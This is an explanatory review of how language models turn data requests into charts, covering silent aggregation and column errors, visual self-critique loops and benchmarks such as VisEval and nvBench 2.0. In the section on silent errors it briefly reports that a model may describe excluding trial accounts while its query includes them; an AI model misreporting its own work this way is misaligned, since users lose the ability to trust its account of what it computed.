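# How reliable are statistical charts made by language models, and does letting the model see and revise its chart help?

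## How a model turns a question about data into a chart, and where it can go wrong

Text-to-visualization is the task of turning a request in ordinary language, such as "show turnover by region", into a chart of the relevant data. Long before today's language models, programs did this by splitting a sentence into its parts and using fixed rules to match the words to the columns of a table. They worked for explicit requests but failed on loosely worded ones. Large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive, handle loose wording far better. The model writes a short program, and a plotting library draws the chart when that program runs. Much of the research uses the Python language and its library Matplotlib. *VegaChat* (Hostnik and Sokolov, 2026) instead uses Vega-Lite, a compact notation that lists a chart's type, columns and calculations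 and leaves the drawing to separate software, partly because running model-written code is a security risk.

A plotting library draws wrong numbers as neatly as right ones. Tang, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *DEEPCHART* that nobody can tell from a chart alone whether it is faithful to its data. Judging how reliable these charts are, and whether a model can improve its own chart by inspecting it, requires knowing how the model gets from the request to the picture.

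### The steps from request to picture

This invented table lists seven films, with amounts in millions.

| Film | Year | Budget | Takings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 90 | 150 |
| B | 1 | 110 | 170 |
| C | 2 | 40 | 60 |
| D | 2 | 50 | 70 |
| E | 2 | 60 | 50 |
| F | 2 | 70 | 90 |
| G | 2 | 80 | 30 |

Suppose a user gives a model this table with the request "Show how film budgets have changed." (Research papers often call a request a query or an utterance.) The model first has to work out that the request is about a quantity, the budget, and how it changes over time. Then it has to find the right table, unless the user has supplied only one. *Are LLMs ready to help non-expert users to make charts* (Suleymanli, Lageweg and colleagues, 2025) uses the public data of Statistics Netherlands, which contain thousands of tables, and the word "labour" can lead to employment figures or to births.

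Next the model chooses the columns, Year and Budget, and decides whether to filter out any rows, which this request gives no reason to do. To reduce the seven budgets to one value per year, the model groups the films by year and combines the budgets in each group, perhaps by adding or averaging them. It picks a chart type, such as a line chart, and assigns the columns to visible parts of the chart, with the year on the horizontal axis and the combined budget on the vertical axis. In a table with more columns, it might also assign genre to colour. Finally, it writes these choices as code, which a computer runs to render the chart.

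Tian, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *ChartGPT*, made a model take most of these steps one at a time. Their system asks for the columns, then the filter, the aggregation, the chart type, the axes and colours, and finally the sorting order, adding each answer to the prompt for the next question. For the film request, the answers might be Year and Budget; no filter; average Budget; line; Year across and average Budget up; no sorting. They worried that a single wrong value can spoil the operations that follow. If the model had answered "Takings" instead of "Budget" at the start, every later step would have run normally on takings.

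Other systems have the model write the whole script at once. The survey *State of the Art of LLM-Enabled Interaction with Visualization* (2026) describes systems in which the same code both transforms the data and draws the chart. The individual choices are still in the script, often as a single line or word, but a user who looks only at the chart won't see them.

The model also makes these choices with little of the data in its prompt, since a long table does not fit. Tian and colleagues supply the column names and the top two rows, while Hostnik and Sokolov supply the first five rows. *VisEval* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) supplies the column names and ten sample rows. From the top two rows of the film table, a model would learn about films A and B, both from year one, but would not see that year two has more films and cheaper ones. It also could not know how a value further down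 is spelled. Hostnik and Sokolov mention a filter for "JP" where the data have "Japan", which is valid code but produces an empty chart.

### Three errors, and why they pass unnoticed

Variable selection is the choice of which columns the chart shows, and an error here makes the chart show the wrong quantity. With the film table, a script might add up Takings when the user asked about budgets. The line would then fall slightly, from 320 in year one to 300 in year two, and if the script also titled the chart "Film budgets by year", a reader couldn't detect the mistake from the chart alone. Similar column names can lead to this error. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *nvBench 2.0*, give the example of a request for the "gross" of films when the table has one column for worldwide gross and another for local gross.

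In a chart-type error, the numbers are right but the type of chart does not suit them or the request. A pie chart of the average budgets would give year one 62.5 percent of the circle and year two 37.5 percent. Pie slices represent shares of a whole, but two yearly averages are not parts of a whole. The pie also does not show the order of the years, which was the point of the request. Some departures from the expected type are harmless. With only two years, a pair of bars would work about as well as a line.

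Aggregation means combining many rows into one plotted value, for example by sum, mean or count, within chosen groups. The choice of aggregate can reverse the trend a chart shows. In the film table, the total budget rises from 200 in year one to 300 in year two, while the mean budget falls from 100 to 60. Line charts of the total and the mean would both be tidy and have the same axes, but they would show opposite trends. The total is the number of films times their mean budget. The number of films grew from 2 to 5, a factor of 2.5, while the mean shrank to 0.6 of its former value, so the total grew by a factor of 2.5 × 0.6 = 1.5. The same reversal happens whenever the number of rows grows by a larger factor than the mean shrinks by.

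A line showing total film budgets and a line showing the mean can both be accurate. The total shows how much the industry spends, and the mean shows whether films are getting cheaper on average. "Show how film budgets have changed" could refer to either, and two novices who made charts with ChatGPT ended up with opposite trends.

The sum and the mean can also both mislead. *Surfacing Visualization Mirages* (McNutt, Kindlmann and Correll, 2020) plots a real data set on energy use by country. The sum dropped steeply in 2012, which might look like a worldwide turn to saving energy, while the mean rose sharply. Both changes came from missing data. Far fewer countries had a figure for 2012, and those that did were all members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose energy use is higher in every year. Fixing this chart required someone to notice the missing rows, whichever calculation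 they chose.

Each of these mistakes can be a silent error, which produces a normal-looking chart and no error message. McNutt and colleagues call a chart a "mirage" when it seems to support a message that closer inspection undermines. They exclude charts that fail to appear or have visible glitches, since those don't mislead anyone. Silent errors also occur in data work without charts. Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Fail Loudly*, describe a script meant to place two top-five rankings side by side. It contained no rule for pairing the rows, so the software combined every row of one ranking with every row of the other and returned a well-formed table of 25 rows. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives a business example much like the film table, in which a report showed total revenue but the decision depended on revenue per customer. It also warns that a model may write that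 it left out trial accounts when its database query includes them. The text that comes with a chart is therefore weak evidence about the calculation.

### What a check has to compare

These errors differ in what a checker, human or machine, must hold side by side to find them.

Some errors can be seen from the chart alone. Year labels may overlap, a title may run off the edge, or a legend may cover the line. Some calculation errors are also visible this way. If a script doesn't combine the budgets and draws one line through all seven, the line runs straight up and down at each year, and a reader can see that something is wrong without knowing the data or the request.

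The pie chart of average budgets may look good on its own, but it is wrong because the user asked about change over time. A checker can catch this error by comparing the chart with the request. The same comparison would catch a chart that shows totals when the user asked for averages, provided the vertical axis is labeled "Total budget".

The line chart of takings titled "Film budgets by year" passes both tests, because its title matches the request and a line suits a question about time. Only a checker who adds up the columns in the table will find that 320 and 300 are total takings, not total budgets. A wrong filter can be even harder to spot. If a script accidentally drops film C, the year-two mean rises from 60 to 65, and the line still falls, but a little less steeply.

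Labels can shift a mistake from one of these groups to another. Suppose a user asks for the average budget and the script computes the total. If the axis is labeled "Total budget", a checker can find the mistake by comparing the chart with the request. If it is labeled "Budget", the checker has to recompute the values. If it is labeled "Average budget", the chart appears to match the request even though the values are wrong. When the request doesn't specify the calculation, only the user can decide between total and mean.

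*PlotGen* (Goswami, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) divides the checking in a similar way, with separate model-based checkers for numbers, for text such as titles and labels, and for colours and layout. The number checker reads values off the picture and compares them with the original data. It looks for similar trends, since values read off a picture need not match exactly. This suits a chart that plots the table's rows directly. For a chart of yearly means, however, the table holds seven budgets and the picture shows two points, so the checker has to redo the grouping and averaging before comparing them.

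In *VisAudit*, Liu, Kahirov and colleagues (2026) plant flaws in correct charts and define most of them as mismatches between the picture and either its source table or a written summary of what the chart should show. The flaws include a plotted value that disagrees with the table, two series with their data swapped, an axis that cuts off a data point, and a colour that contradicts the summary. Of the flaws on their list, a missing legend could most easily be found by looking carefully at the picture. By default they supply the table, the summary and the plotting code along with the chart, and a checker needs that evidence to find flaws like these.

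On this reasoning, a model that receives only its rendered chart and the request should be able to fix overlapping labels and unsuitable chart types, but it will probably miss a wrong sum unless a label or an implausible value reveals the error.

### Returning errors and pictures to the model

Many systems let the model try again, and they do it in two ways.

Execution feedback helps the model fix code that fails. If the film script refers to a column named "Budgets" that does not exist, Python stops and reports the missing column. The system sends this error to the model, the model corrects the name, and the system runs the script again, up to a fixed number of attempts. Goswami and colleagues use this method for mistakes in syntax, library imports, function arguments and data formats. Hostnik and Sokolov also check that the chart is not empty, and they repair some faults, such as dates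 in the wrong format, with simple rules instead of calling the model.

A script that adds up budgets when the user wanted their average runs without an error, so execution feedback does not catch the mistake. Yan and colleagues try to catch more mistakes by checking operations on the data as well as crashes. Their system can list every value that occurs in a column. If a script then filters for "United States" and the complete list holds only "USA" and "Canada", the system rejects the filter and returns the list. It does not reject a filter based on a partial list, because the value might occur further down the column. This catches some errors that would not crash the script, but only those that conflict with something the system can look up, so it would still miss a sum where the user wanted a mean.

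A visual feedback loop begins after execution feedback has produced code that runs. The system gives the rendered chart, the request and often the code to a critic, which is a model that can read images. The critic compares the chart with the request and writes comments, a model revises the code in response, and the revised code produces the chart for the next round. The loop ends when the critic accepts the chart or the system reaches a limit on rounds. In systems such as MatPlotAgent, the same model can write the code and act as the critic.

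Yang (2026), in *When Visual Critique Helps and Hurts*, observes that a visual critic must perceive the image, compare it with the request, diagnose what is wrong and plan a repair, all in a single reply. A failure at any of these steps can leave a bad chart in place or lead to over-editing, which means changing an adequate chart and making it worse. Over-editing is an easy mistake because the same script contains both the labels and the calculations. A critic might correctly note that the year labels are cramped, and the model might then rewrite the whole script and replace the mean with a sum.

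### Three ways of scoring a chart

To find out whether any of this works, researchers need to score thousands of charts, and the method decides which errors count.

The strictest method checks the plotted values. Chen and colleagues save each chart as SVG, a format that stores a picture as a description of its shapes. Their software reads the bars and points from the file and compares them with the correct data. Notes attached to each correct answer record what the request leaves open, such as whether grouped bars may replace stacked ones. This method catches a wrong sum directly, but it only works for requests explicit enough to have a known answer. The software also cannot read some unusual charts, such as those with two vertical axes, and Chen and colleagues count these charts as failures by default.

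Tang and colleagues check a model's numbers before they are plotted, by comparing the values it extracted and calculated with values from human experts. They report an F1 score, 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of the model's numbers that are correct and R is the share of the correct numbers that the model found. If the correct answer is a mean of 100 for year one and 60 for year two, a model that returns the totals, 200 and 300, scores zero. But the matching ignores which label a number belongs to, so a model that swapped the two means would score a perfect 1 even though the trend would be reversed.

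Another method compares the finished chart with a reference chart that the benchmark treats as correct. Often, researchers give images of both charts to a judge model, which rates their similarity, for instance from 0 to 100. Hostnik and Sokolov also have a version without a judge, which compares the two charts' Vega-Lite notation part by part and gives credit for partial matches.

They object to relying on exact matches because users say what they want to see but seldom how, so a reference chart is only one of several good answers. If the reference for the film request shows means, a chart of totals loses marks even though the request allowed that reading. Even under their more forgiving comparison of notation, a chart with the same information as the reference can score close to zero if one shows its values as positions along an axis and the other shows them as angles. Scoring by resemblance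 can also be too generous, since the film chart with 65 in place of 60 would look very much like its reference.

The remaining method gives a judge model a list of criteria. Tang and colleagues write yes-or-no questions for each chart from the request and the reference, and score the chart by the share of questions it passes. Yang's list covers whether the chart does what the request asks, whether its structure, axes and colours are right, and whether it is readable. Chen and colleagues use a judge only to rate readability from 1 to 5, and tell it to ignore whether the data are correct because they have already checked the plotted values. Suleymanli and colleagues instead have people answer 22 yes-or-no questions about the picture, the data and the code.

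Scoring a chart against a list of criteria shows which ones it failed, and can reward a good chart that looks nothing like the reference. But a judge model that receives the picture and the request without the data has the same information as the critic in a visual feedback loop, so both may overlook the same wrong sum. A round of revision can then raise the score while the plotted numbers stay wrong.

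## Requests that spell everything out: the VisEval benchmark

Wrong charts are easiest to count when the user has left nothing open, because any departure from the request is then an error. VisEval, a benchmark that Chen and colleagues at Microsoft Research and ShanghaiTech University published in 2024, has 2,524 requests over 146 databases, and the requests spell out the columns, the calculation and the chart type. One request is for a stacked bar chart of the number of faculty members by rank and sex, in ascending order of the vertical axis. GPT-4 and the other models in the original test are long out of date, but their error counts are still the clearest record of what goes wrong when the user has already made most of the decisions.

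The team chose explicit requests after a pilot study. Four visualization experts reviewed the charts that four models drew for 300 requests from an older benchmark, nvBench, and found so many basic errors that testing vaguer requests seemed premature. By contrast, nvBench 2.0, by Luo and colleagues, includes ambiguous requests that can have several correct charts.

### Cleaning nvBench

nvBench pairs 25,750 requests with reference charts over 153 databases. Software generated it from a collection of database questions, and some of the requests make no sense. One is for a pie chart of students' ages, though ages are not shares of anything. Others put staff ID numbers on a scale, as if a higher ID meant more of something. There are ambiguous requests too, such as a comparison by "name" when the product table and the manufacturer table both have a column called that, or a grouping of dates "by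 time" that could mean years, months or weekdays.

The reference charts also contain mistakes. One has a manufacturer called "Fujits", and another gives a rent total of 1,297 instead of 1,297.3186. Some merge several years into one point although the user wanted a value for each year.

Chen and colleagues cleaned the set in stages, first using simple rules to remove 19,898 pairs. Of these, 10,354 were near-copies of other requests that differed only in how they sorted the chart, and 6,442 treated IDs or codes as quantities. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini-Pro then voted on whether each remaining request was clear and reasonable, which removed 1,432 more. Human experts removed another 1,369, rewrote some of the others and corrected the references. Finally, the team dropped 539 requests that all four tested models could answer without a worked example in the prompt.

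The vote probably made the test a little easier for GPT-4, which had helped to remove requests it rated unclear. Dropping the 539 easy requests made the test harder. If they had been kept and GPT-4 had answered them all correctly again, its pass rate would have been about 80 percent instead of the published 75.27 percent.

Tests on nvBench, the uncleaned set, counted some correct charts as wrong. In *Visualization Generation with Large Language Models*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024) ran six small open models on nvBench and examined the failures. In one case, the model's chart was correct, but the reference chart was missing a product label, Sony. In another, the reference had dropped the decimals from every rent before adding them up, so the model's correct total did not match. A request for the share of staff in each rank was paired with a reference chart about gender. Up to 18.39 percent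 of requests named no chart type, so a model could fail one of these by drawing a sensible bar chart when the reference was a pie chart.

Even with the best prompting method, only about 66 percent of the models' code produced a chart, so bad labels were not the main reason for the low scores in that test. But an nvBench score combines the models' mistakes with the benchmark's own, and nobody can tell from the score how much comes from each.

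### Three checks and a quality score

VisEval first runs the code in an isolated environment and checks that the script contains a command to draw something. A script that fails either step counts as "invalid".

If the script passes, software reads the chart from its SVG file and compares the chart type and plotted values with the reference. If the values don't match and the user did not say which column belongs on which axis, the software swaps the columns and compares again. Once the values match, it checks the order of the bars separately, because two bars of equal height can correctly appear in either order. A chart that fails any of these comparisons is "illegal", which means only that it does not do what the user asked.

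For charts that pass both checks, GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that reads images, rates readability from 1 to 5. Chen and colleagues found that it missed text that ran off the edge of the chart, sometimes perhaps because it could infer the whole word from the visible part. It also mistook whole numbers on an axis for decimals. They therefore measured overflow and overlap with ordinary software and gave the model the axis values as text. With these changes, its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.843 with the average rating of three experts (1 would mean identical rankings), compared with 0.507 without them. The average correlation between pairs of experts was 0.782.

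GPT-4V also tended to find fault with correct charts, and often judged properly sorted bars to be out of order, so the prompt instructs it to ignore data and order. A critic in a visual feedback loop has to check both, often without measurements from the SVG file, and is likely to cause over-editing if it finds fault with correct charts.

The quality score combines all three checks. An invalid or illegal chart gets zero, so a good-looking chart of the wrong numbers scores the same as code that crashes. Any other chart gets its readability rating, up to a maximum of 5.

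### How often the charts were wrong

Each prompt contained the column names, sample rows and one worked example. The last column of this table is calculated from the published rates.

| Model and library | Did not render | Rendered but broke the request | Passed | Quality score | Share of rendered charts that broke the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Matplotlib | 3.29% | 21.44% | 75.27% | 2.89 | 22% |
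| GPT-4, Seaborn | 25.41% | 15.89% | 58.70% | 2.31 | 21% |
| GPT-3.5, Matplotlib | 8.79% | 29.42% | 61.79% | 2.21 | 32% |
| Gemini-Pro, Matplotlib | 14.35% | 34.06% | 51.59% | 2.06 | 40% |
| CodeLlama-7B, Matplotlib | 42.95% | 28.88% | 28.17% | 1.11 | 51% |

GPT-4 failed on about a quarter of the requests when it used Matplotlib, and in 87 percent of those failures the code still rendered a chart. Execution feedback could have repaired the few crashes, but it would not have detected the other failures.

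With Seaborn, a library built on Matplotlib that needs fewer lines of code, GPT-4's pass rate fell to 58.70 percent, entirely because more scripts crashed. Chen and colleagues had expected Seaborn to help, and they suggest that the models had seen less Seaborn code in training. With either library, about one in five of the charts that rendered did not meet the request.

With Matplotlib, GPT-4 plotted wrong values in 11.04 percent of cases, put the data in the wrong order in 9.61 percent and used the wrong chart type in 2.01 percent, with some overlap. Wrong values are the most serious error, since bars in the wrong order still have the right heights. The published rate for wrong values does not distinguish between using the wrong column and making a wrong calculation, because both produce values that fail to match.

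Chart-type errors were rare, as expected when the user names the type and the benchmark has only seven common ones. Models make more errors with less common types. In *Evaluating LLMs for Visualization Generation and Understanding*, Khan, Chandak and Mukherjea (2025) asked four models for 24 chart types, using simple prompts that named the columns. GPT-4o drew 23 correctly, GPT-3.5 drew 19, Gemini 1.5 Pro 18 and Claude 3 Opus 17. When asked for a range plot, which shows the span between two values, Claude produced box plots.

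The average readability scores can mislead because only charts that pass the earlier checks get a rating, and GPT-4 passed many more of the difficult ones than CodeLlama-7B, the weakest model. With Matplotlib, CodeLlama-7B averaged 3.87 and GPT-4 averaged 3.80. But on the 415 charts that both models got right, GPT-4 scored 4.04 and CodeLlama-7B scored 3.92.

### What the wrong charts looked like

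One request called for a stacked bar chart from a table of ships, and all four models made mistakes. CodeLlama's code did not run. Gemini-Pro plotted the ships' total tonnage instead of the number of ships, and left one type of ship out of the legend. GPT-3.5 did not sort the bars and placed the legend outside the picture. GPT-4 came closest, though some of its text ran off the edge of the picture.

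The main cause of wrong values was that the model misunderstood the table. In one database, a table of staff and the activities they took part in had duplicate rows. GPT-4 counted the rows without removing the repeats, so a lecturer with two identical rows was counted twice. In another script, a comment described a count of students and faculty members, but the code below it counted the records for each activity, so a user who checked only the comments would have missed the error.

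A checker can't tell from the chart alone that a lecturer was counted twice. They would have to go back to the table, notice the repeated rows and know that each row was supposed to represent a different person.

Some mistakes involved only the drawing. One script drew bars on top of each other, and another put the name of a variable in the legend as if it were a category. A third sorted by total passengers when the user had asked for descending order by location. The heights in that chart could all be right, and sorting by size looks natural, so only someone who knew the request would notice the mistake.

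### Adding tables that the chart does not need

In the main test, the models received only the tables that each chart required, so they did not have to find the relevant ones. VisEval's databases contain 748 tables, or about five per database, and a real user may not know which ones matter.

Chen and colleagues therefore reran the test with a mild version of the problem, adding two randomly chosen unused tables to each prompt, or fewer if the database didn't have two. GPT-4's pass rate fell from 75.27 to 65.86 percent. GPT-3.5 lost about 7 points and CodeLlama nearly 11, while Gemini-Pro dropped from 51.59 to 31.80 percent.

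Showing the model more rows of the right table, however, did not help. GPT-3.5 passed 61.79 percent of the time with ten sample rows, 61.50 percent with twenty and 61.68 percent with thirty. The tables average about 2,100 rows, so a model shown thirty would still not see a duplicate further down.

### Results since 2024

*NVAGENT* (Ouyang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed later results on VisEval, from a system called nvAgent that divides the work among three model-based agents. A processor picks out the relevant tables and columns, and a composer plans the chart in a short notation that resembles SQL, the standard language for database queries. A validator then translates the plan into Python, runs the code and returns any error message to the composer for another attempt.

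They report pass rates separately for charts that need one table (about 60 percent of VisEval) and charts that need several (about 40 percent). The plain prompt in this comparison is CoML4VIS, the prompt from the original test.

| Model | nvAgent, one table | Plain prompt, one table | nvAgent, several tables | Plain prompt, several tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.63% | 75.17% | 81.07% | 71.84% |
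| GPT-4o-mini | 75.16% | 73.88% | 65.85% | 56.92% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 76.08% | 64.54% | 64.29% | 55.98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 59.87% | 59.54% | 41.02% | 43.32% |

With the plain prompt, GPT-4o had a weighted average pass rate of about 74 percent across both subsets, slightly below GPT-4's in 2024. The workflow raised GPT-4o's pass rate by about ten points but made little difference for Qwen, the smallest model in the comparison.

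Adding the validator cut the share of GPT-4o's single-table scripts that failed to render from 5.80 to 0.72 percent, but the share that rendered a chart that did not match the request rose from 12.22 to 13.63 percent. On balance, about 70 percent of the scripts that no longer crashed produced correct charts, and the rest produced wrong ones. The pattern was the same but larger for GPT-3.5, with 15 fewer crashes and 3 more wrong charts per hundred requests. With the validator, about 95 percent of GPT-4o's remaining single-table failures were charts that rendered but were wrong.

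The processor first chooses the relevant tables and columns, which the unused-table test suggested would help. With GPT-3.5, it raised the pass rate on multi-table charts from 57.77 to 64.29 percent. GPT-4o's overall pass rate was about the same with the processor (83.80 percent) as without it (83.97 percent).

Many of the remaining errors involved dates. In one breakdown by Ouyang and colleagues, 37 percent of line charts failed, compared with 12 percent of bar charts. They attribute this partly to the model and partly to their own translation step, which handled date grouping badly.

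*CODS* (2025) gives its main VisEval results for GPT-3.5, with a quality score of 2.46. It also reports that on one subset of the benchmark, with the same GPT-4 model, the share of charts that broke the request fell from 31.14 to 26.39 percent. It explains the drop by saying that complex data operations are a main source of such charts.

Other recent work has moved away from VisEval's original requests. *MultiVis-Agent* (2026) retests nvAgent with Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, but on a different benchmark. In *Do the Numbers Match the Plot?* (2026), Fu, Huang and colleagues kept 166 VisEval datasets and had a model write a new open-ended request for each. Six small and mid-sized models planned the charts, and each averaged between 4.55 and 4.63 out of 5 overall. Fu and colleagues warn against treating these as VisEval scores. They gave their judge, GPT-5.1, the request and the picture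 but not the data, so a chart with double-counted staff could have earned full marks.

In *VisCodeBench*, Nguyen, Elton and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark of 2,672 tasks, the closest thing to an update of VisEval for stronger models. They object that many earlier benchmarks, including VisEval, start from automatically generated charts and requests, and they took theirs from course notebooks, scientific papers and the website Our World in Data. They tested coding agents, programs that let a model write, run and correct code without supervision. Codex with GPT-5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 produced a chart for every task, and 90 to 97 percent of the charts had the right type.

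The plotted data matched the reference less well. Nguyen and colleagues score this match from 0 to 1, with credit for partial matches. The best score was 0.81, on the charts from scientific papers, and no system scored above 0.69 on those from Our World in Data. Preparing the data was again the difficult part. On the scientific charts, Opus 4.7 scored 0.86 when the data were ready to plot and 0.73 when they first needed reshaping or further calculation.

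A similarity of 0.81 can't be compared with GPT-4's pass rate, because it doesn't mean that 81 percent of the charts were right. Some of the shortfall may also come from details missing from the requests. When the team replaced the human-written requests with more explicit machine-written ones, Codex with GPT-5 did significantly better on the notebook and scientific tasks.

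## Requests that leave the column, chart or calculation open

Few people write requests as complete as VisEval's. A more typical one is "Show the gross trend of comedy and action movies by year", which Luo and colleagues use to introduce nvBench 2.0. The film table has columns for both worldwide and local gross, so "gross" could mean either. "Comedy and action" calls for a filter on the Genre column, which the request doesn't name. "By year" means grouping films by release year and combining their grosses, but the request doesn't specify how to combine them. The "trend" could be shown as a line chart or a bar chart.

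Combining two columns, two chart types and two calculations (Luo and colleagues show the average and the maximum) gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible charts, and including a yearly total would add four more. The choice of column can change which film appears to have earned more. In the two rows they print, an action film from 2009 earned more than a comedy from 2005 worldwide (41.2 million against 25.6 million) but less locally (10.3 million against 12.1 million).

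When a request doesn't specify local or worldwide gross, one chart can show local gross and another worldwide gross without either using the wrong column. A variable-selection error then has to mean choosing a column that no sensible reading of the request allows, such as the films' budgets.

### Building requests with several right answers

Luo and colleagues start with a finished chart and work backwards to a request. Their film example starts with a bar chart of mean local gross per year for films released after 2000. Software breaks the chart into its choices and then loosens some of them. It replaces local gross with a choice between the two gross columns, and the bars with the task "trend", which allows bars or a line. It also swaps the date filter for one on genre. A logic solver then lists every combination that obeys basic rules of charting, such as grouping dates before plotting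 them. A language model writes a request to fit the resulting charts, and a further check looks for choices lost or added in the wording.

The resulting request asks for the trend of the "mean gross". It has four accepted charts, because either of the two gross columns can be drawn as bars or a line. Without the word "mean" it would have eight, and Luo and colleagues keep only requests with at most five.

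The set of accepted charts still depends on choices built into the software. All four charts separate comedy from action by colour, so a single line for both genres together would count as wrong, although the wording of the request hardly rules it out.

The full benchmark has 7,878 requests and 24,076 accepted charts, about three per request. Half of the ambiguities concern how to transform the data, for instance by grouping or averaging. Another 23 percent concern which column goes on which axis or colour, 16 percent which data to select, and 10 percent the chart type. These shares reflect how the software introduced ambiguity into the charts, and are weak evidence of how often real users are vague in each way.

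### Scoring a set of charts

Luo and colleagues ask each model for one to five charts per request. Precision is the share of the model's charts that are in the accepted set, and recall is the share of the accepted set that the model produced. They calculate both on 751 test requests, for the first chart, the first three and the first five.

| Model | First chart accepted | Precision, up to five charts | Recall, up to five charts |
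|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.07% | 95.52% | 46.79% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.88% | 81.76% | 54.65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.68% | 89.33% | 47.17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, told to reason in steps | 93.61% | 86.23% | 64.08% |
| Step-Text2Vis | 99.20% | 91.17% | 79.74% |

GPT-4o's first chart was almost always one of the accepted ones. A single chart can cover only half of a set of two accepted charts and a fifth of a set of five, so one accepted chart per request would give a recall of about 37 percent with this mix of requests. GPT-4o's first charts reached 36.56 percent. Four more attempts raised that by only ten points, so it seldom offered the other readings even when the prompt invited them.

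Luo and colleagues trained Step-Text2Vis, a version of Qwen2.5-7B, on nvBench 2.0, using worked explanations of how each request leads to its charts. The trained model found far more of the accepted charts than GPT-4o did. Some of that gain probably comes from learning which readings this benchmark accepts, so it may not carry over fully to requests that people write themselves.

An open request can still have wrong answers. One request asks for "the distribution of games played by team", from a table with a row for each player and a column for games played. Counting the rows gives the number of players in each team, which is not a valid interpretation of the request. Another asks for a distribution of IDs, and the faulty answer includes store names and email addresses. Luo and colleagues also reject a box plot of total sales by product category, because a box plot needs several values per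 category and a total is only one value.

### Comparing a chart with a single reference

Hostnik and Sokolov, who object to demanding an exact match with one reference chart, designed two measures that forgive some of the differences.

Their Spec Score compares the Vega-Lite notation of the two charts. It is a weighted sum of how well they match on chart type, data transformations and which columns the axes and colours show, with the columns weighted most. Titles and line colours don't count. Swapping the two axes doesn't lower the score, and drawing bars instead of a line lowers it only a little if the data are the same, unless the user named the chart type. Invalid notation scores zero.

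Hostnik and Sokolov score the axes and colours with F2 = 5PR / (4P + R), a form of F1 that gives more weight to recall (R) than to precision (P). Suppose a user asks how takings have changed over time, and the reference chart shows year, takings and a colour for each genre. On a simple count of columns, a chart of year and takings has a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3, which gives 0.71. It loses more than a quarter of the marks on the most heavily weighted part of the score because it omits genre, which the user never mentioned.

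For the Vision Score, GPT-4o judges images of both charts against the request, awarding 0, 1 or 2 points each for chart type, columns shown, data transformation, appearance and compliance with the request. This works for charts from any library and can detect similarities that are not apparent in the notation. When two charts showed the same information, one using positions and the other angles, the Spec Score was 0.6 percent and the Vision Score was 78 percent.

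Hostnik and Sokolov's system, running on GPT-4o-mini, averaged 83.9 percent on the Spec Score and 85.1 percent on the Vision Score for a collection of fairly simple requests. On ChartLLM, a set of 48 harder real-world charts, it averaged 52.6 and 56.7 percent. People had written a command, a short query and a question to request each ChartLLM chart, and both scores were lower for the questions.

Hostnik and Sokolov suggest that the difference arises because questions leave more room for interpretation, while all three wordings share one reference chart. They also looked through the charts and found that the references often contained more information than the user had requested. Broken charts don't explain the difference, because the system sent invalid notation back to the model for up to five more attempts, and empty charts were not a particular problem for questions even before those retries.

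That explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. They had people rate 171 charts, and the ratings correlated with the Spec Score at 0.65 and with the Vision Score at 0.71. The raters were judging how well each chart matched the reference, given the request, so the correlations show that the scores capture resemblance. But a chart that looks different from the reference might still answer the question. Finding out whether it does would require checking each chart against the question and the data without seeing the reference. Without such a check, the lower scores are weak evidence that questions lead to more errors.

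### Asking the same question a hundred times

A model can also give different charts for the same request, because language models choose each piece of text partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. In *One Run Is Not Enough*, Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho (2026) measured the effect of this randomness by asking GPT-4o 41 data-science questions from undergraduate courses at the University of Edinburgh, 100 times each, at a temperature of 1.

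Each answer scores between 0 and 3, with one point for finishing with an acceptable kind of result, one for matching the expected answer, and one for working code that solves the problem. Code that does not run directly earns half a point. Instability is the standard deviation of these scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

GPT-4o's instability was 0.99 on visualization questions of medium difficulty. Ni and colleagues conclude that the same question produced correct and failed answers almost equally often. This fits a rescaling that divides the standard deviation of the scores by 1.5, its largest possible value on a scale of 0 to 3. If a share p of the runs scores 3 and the rest score 0, instability is then 2√(p(1 − p)), and a value of 0.99 means that between 43 and 57 percent of the runs succeeded.

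However, they do not say what they divide by. The highest value they report is exactly 1.00, for hard questions about fitting predictive models. If they divided by the largest spread they observed, 0.99 would mean only that the medium visualization questions were almost as variable as those hard questions. Pooling several questions could also raise the figure, since a question that GPT-4o always gets right and another that it always gets wrong would add spread even if its results never changed from run to run.

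Ni and colleagues give the example of a question they class as hard, which asks for the distribution of scores in a table of course evaluations, whether it is skewed, and what that implies about how students rate courses. The expected chart is a histogram, though the question doesn't name one. They marked each run on several yes-or-no criteria. They accepted the assignment of data to axes in 87 percent of runs, and most of the charts they rejected did not have the expected frequency on the vertical axis. They accepted the type of shape in 76 percent of runs, and the match between the chart and its interpretation in 68 percent. Some runs added a box plot, and some histograms had odd gaps.

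None of the 100 runs met the criterion for scales, because the charts trimmed some of the values and so never matched the expected chart. This was the most consistent result, so it adds nothing to a measure of variation. A user who ran the question ten times and got ten trimmed histograms might trust them more because they matched.

Ni and colleagues used 41 of their 100 questions and tested only OpenAI models, between March and June 2025. The 0.99 figure comes from GPT-4o alone, at one temperature, and they do not claim that newer models vary as much. A lower temperature usually reduces variation, but if a request allows two columns, a model's choice is still a guess even when it picks the same one every time.

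### When a different chart is an error

When repeated runs produce different charts, the model may be unreliable, or the request may be unclear and each run may have interpreted it in a different reasonable way. GPT-4o's scores on medium visualization questions suggest that the model was unreliable. A run that drew a sensible but unexpected chart would lose the point for matching and at most half a point for its code, so it would keep at least 1.5 of 3 points. If all the variation were of this kind, instability could not exceed 0.5 when the divisor is 1.5. GPT-4o's instability of 0.99 on these questions requires many runs that failed almost completely. Instability was also high on medium and hard questions about preparing data and fitting models, where an unclear choice of chart is unlikely to be the cause.

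The histogram question shows both kinds of variation. Adding a box plot is reasonable for a question about skew. If the charts without frequencies showed proportions instead, they would have the same shape as the frequency charts. The odd gaps look like a drawing fault, and trimming the values could hide the tail that a reader needs to judge the skew.

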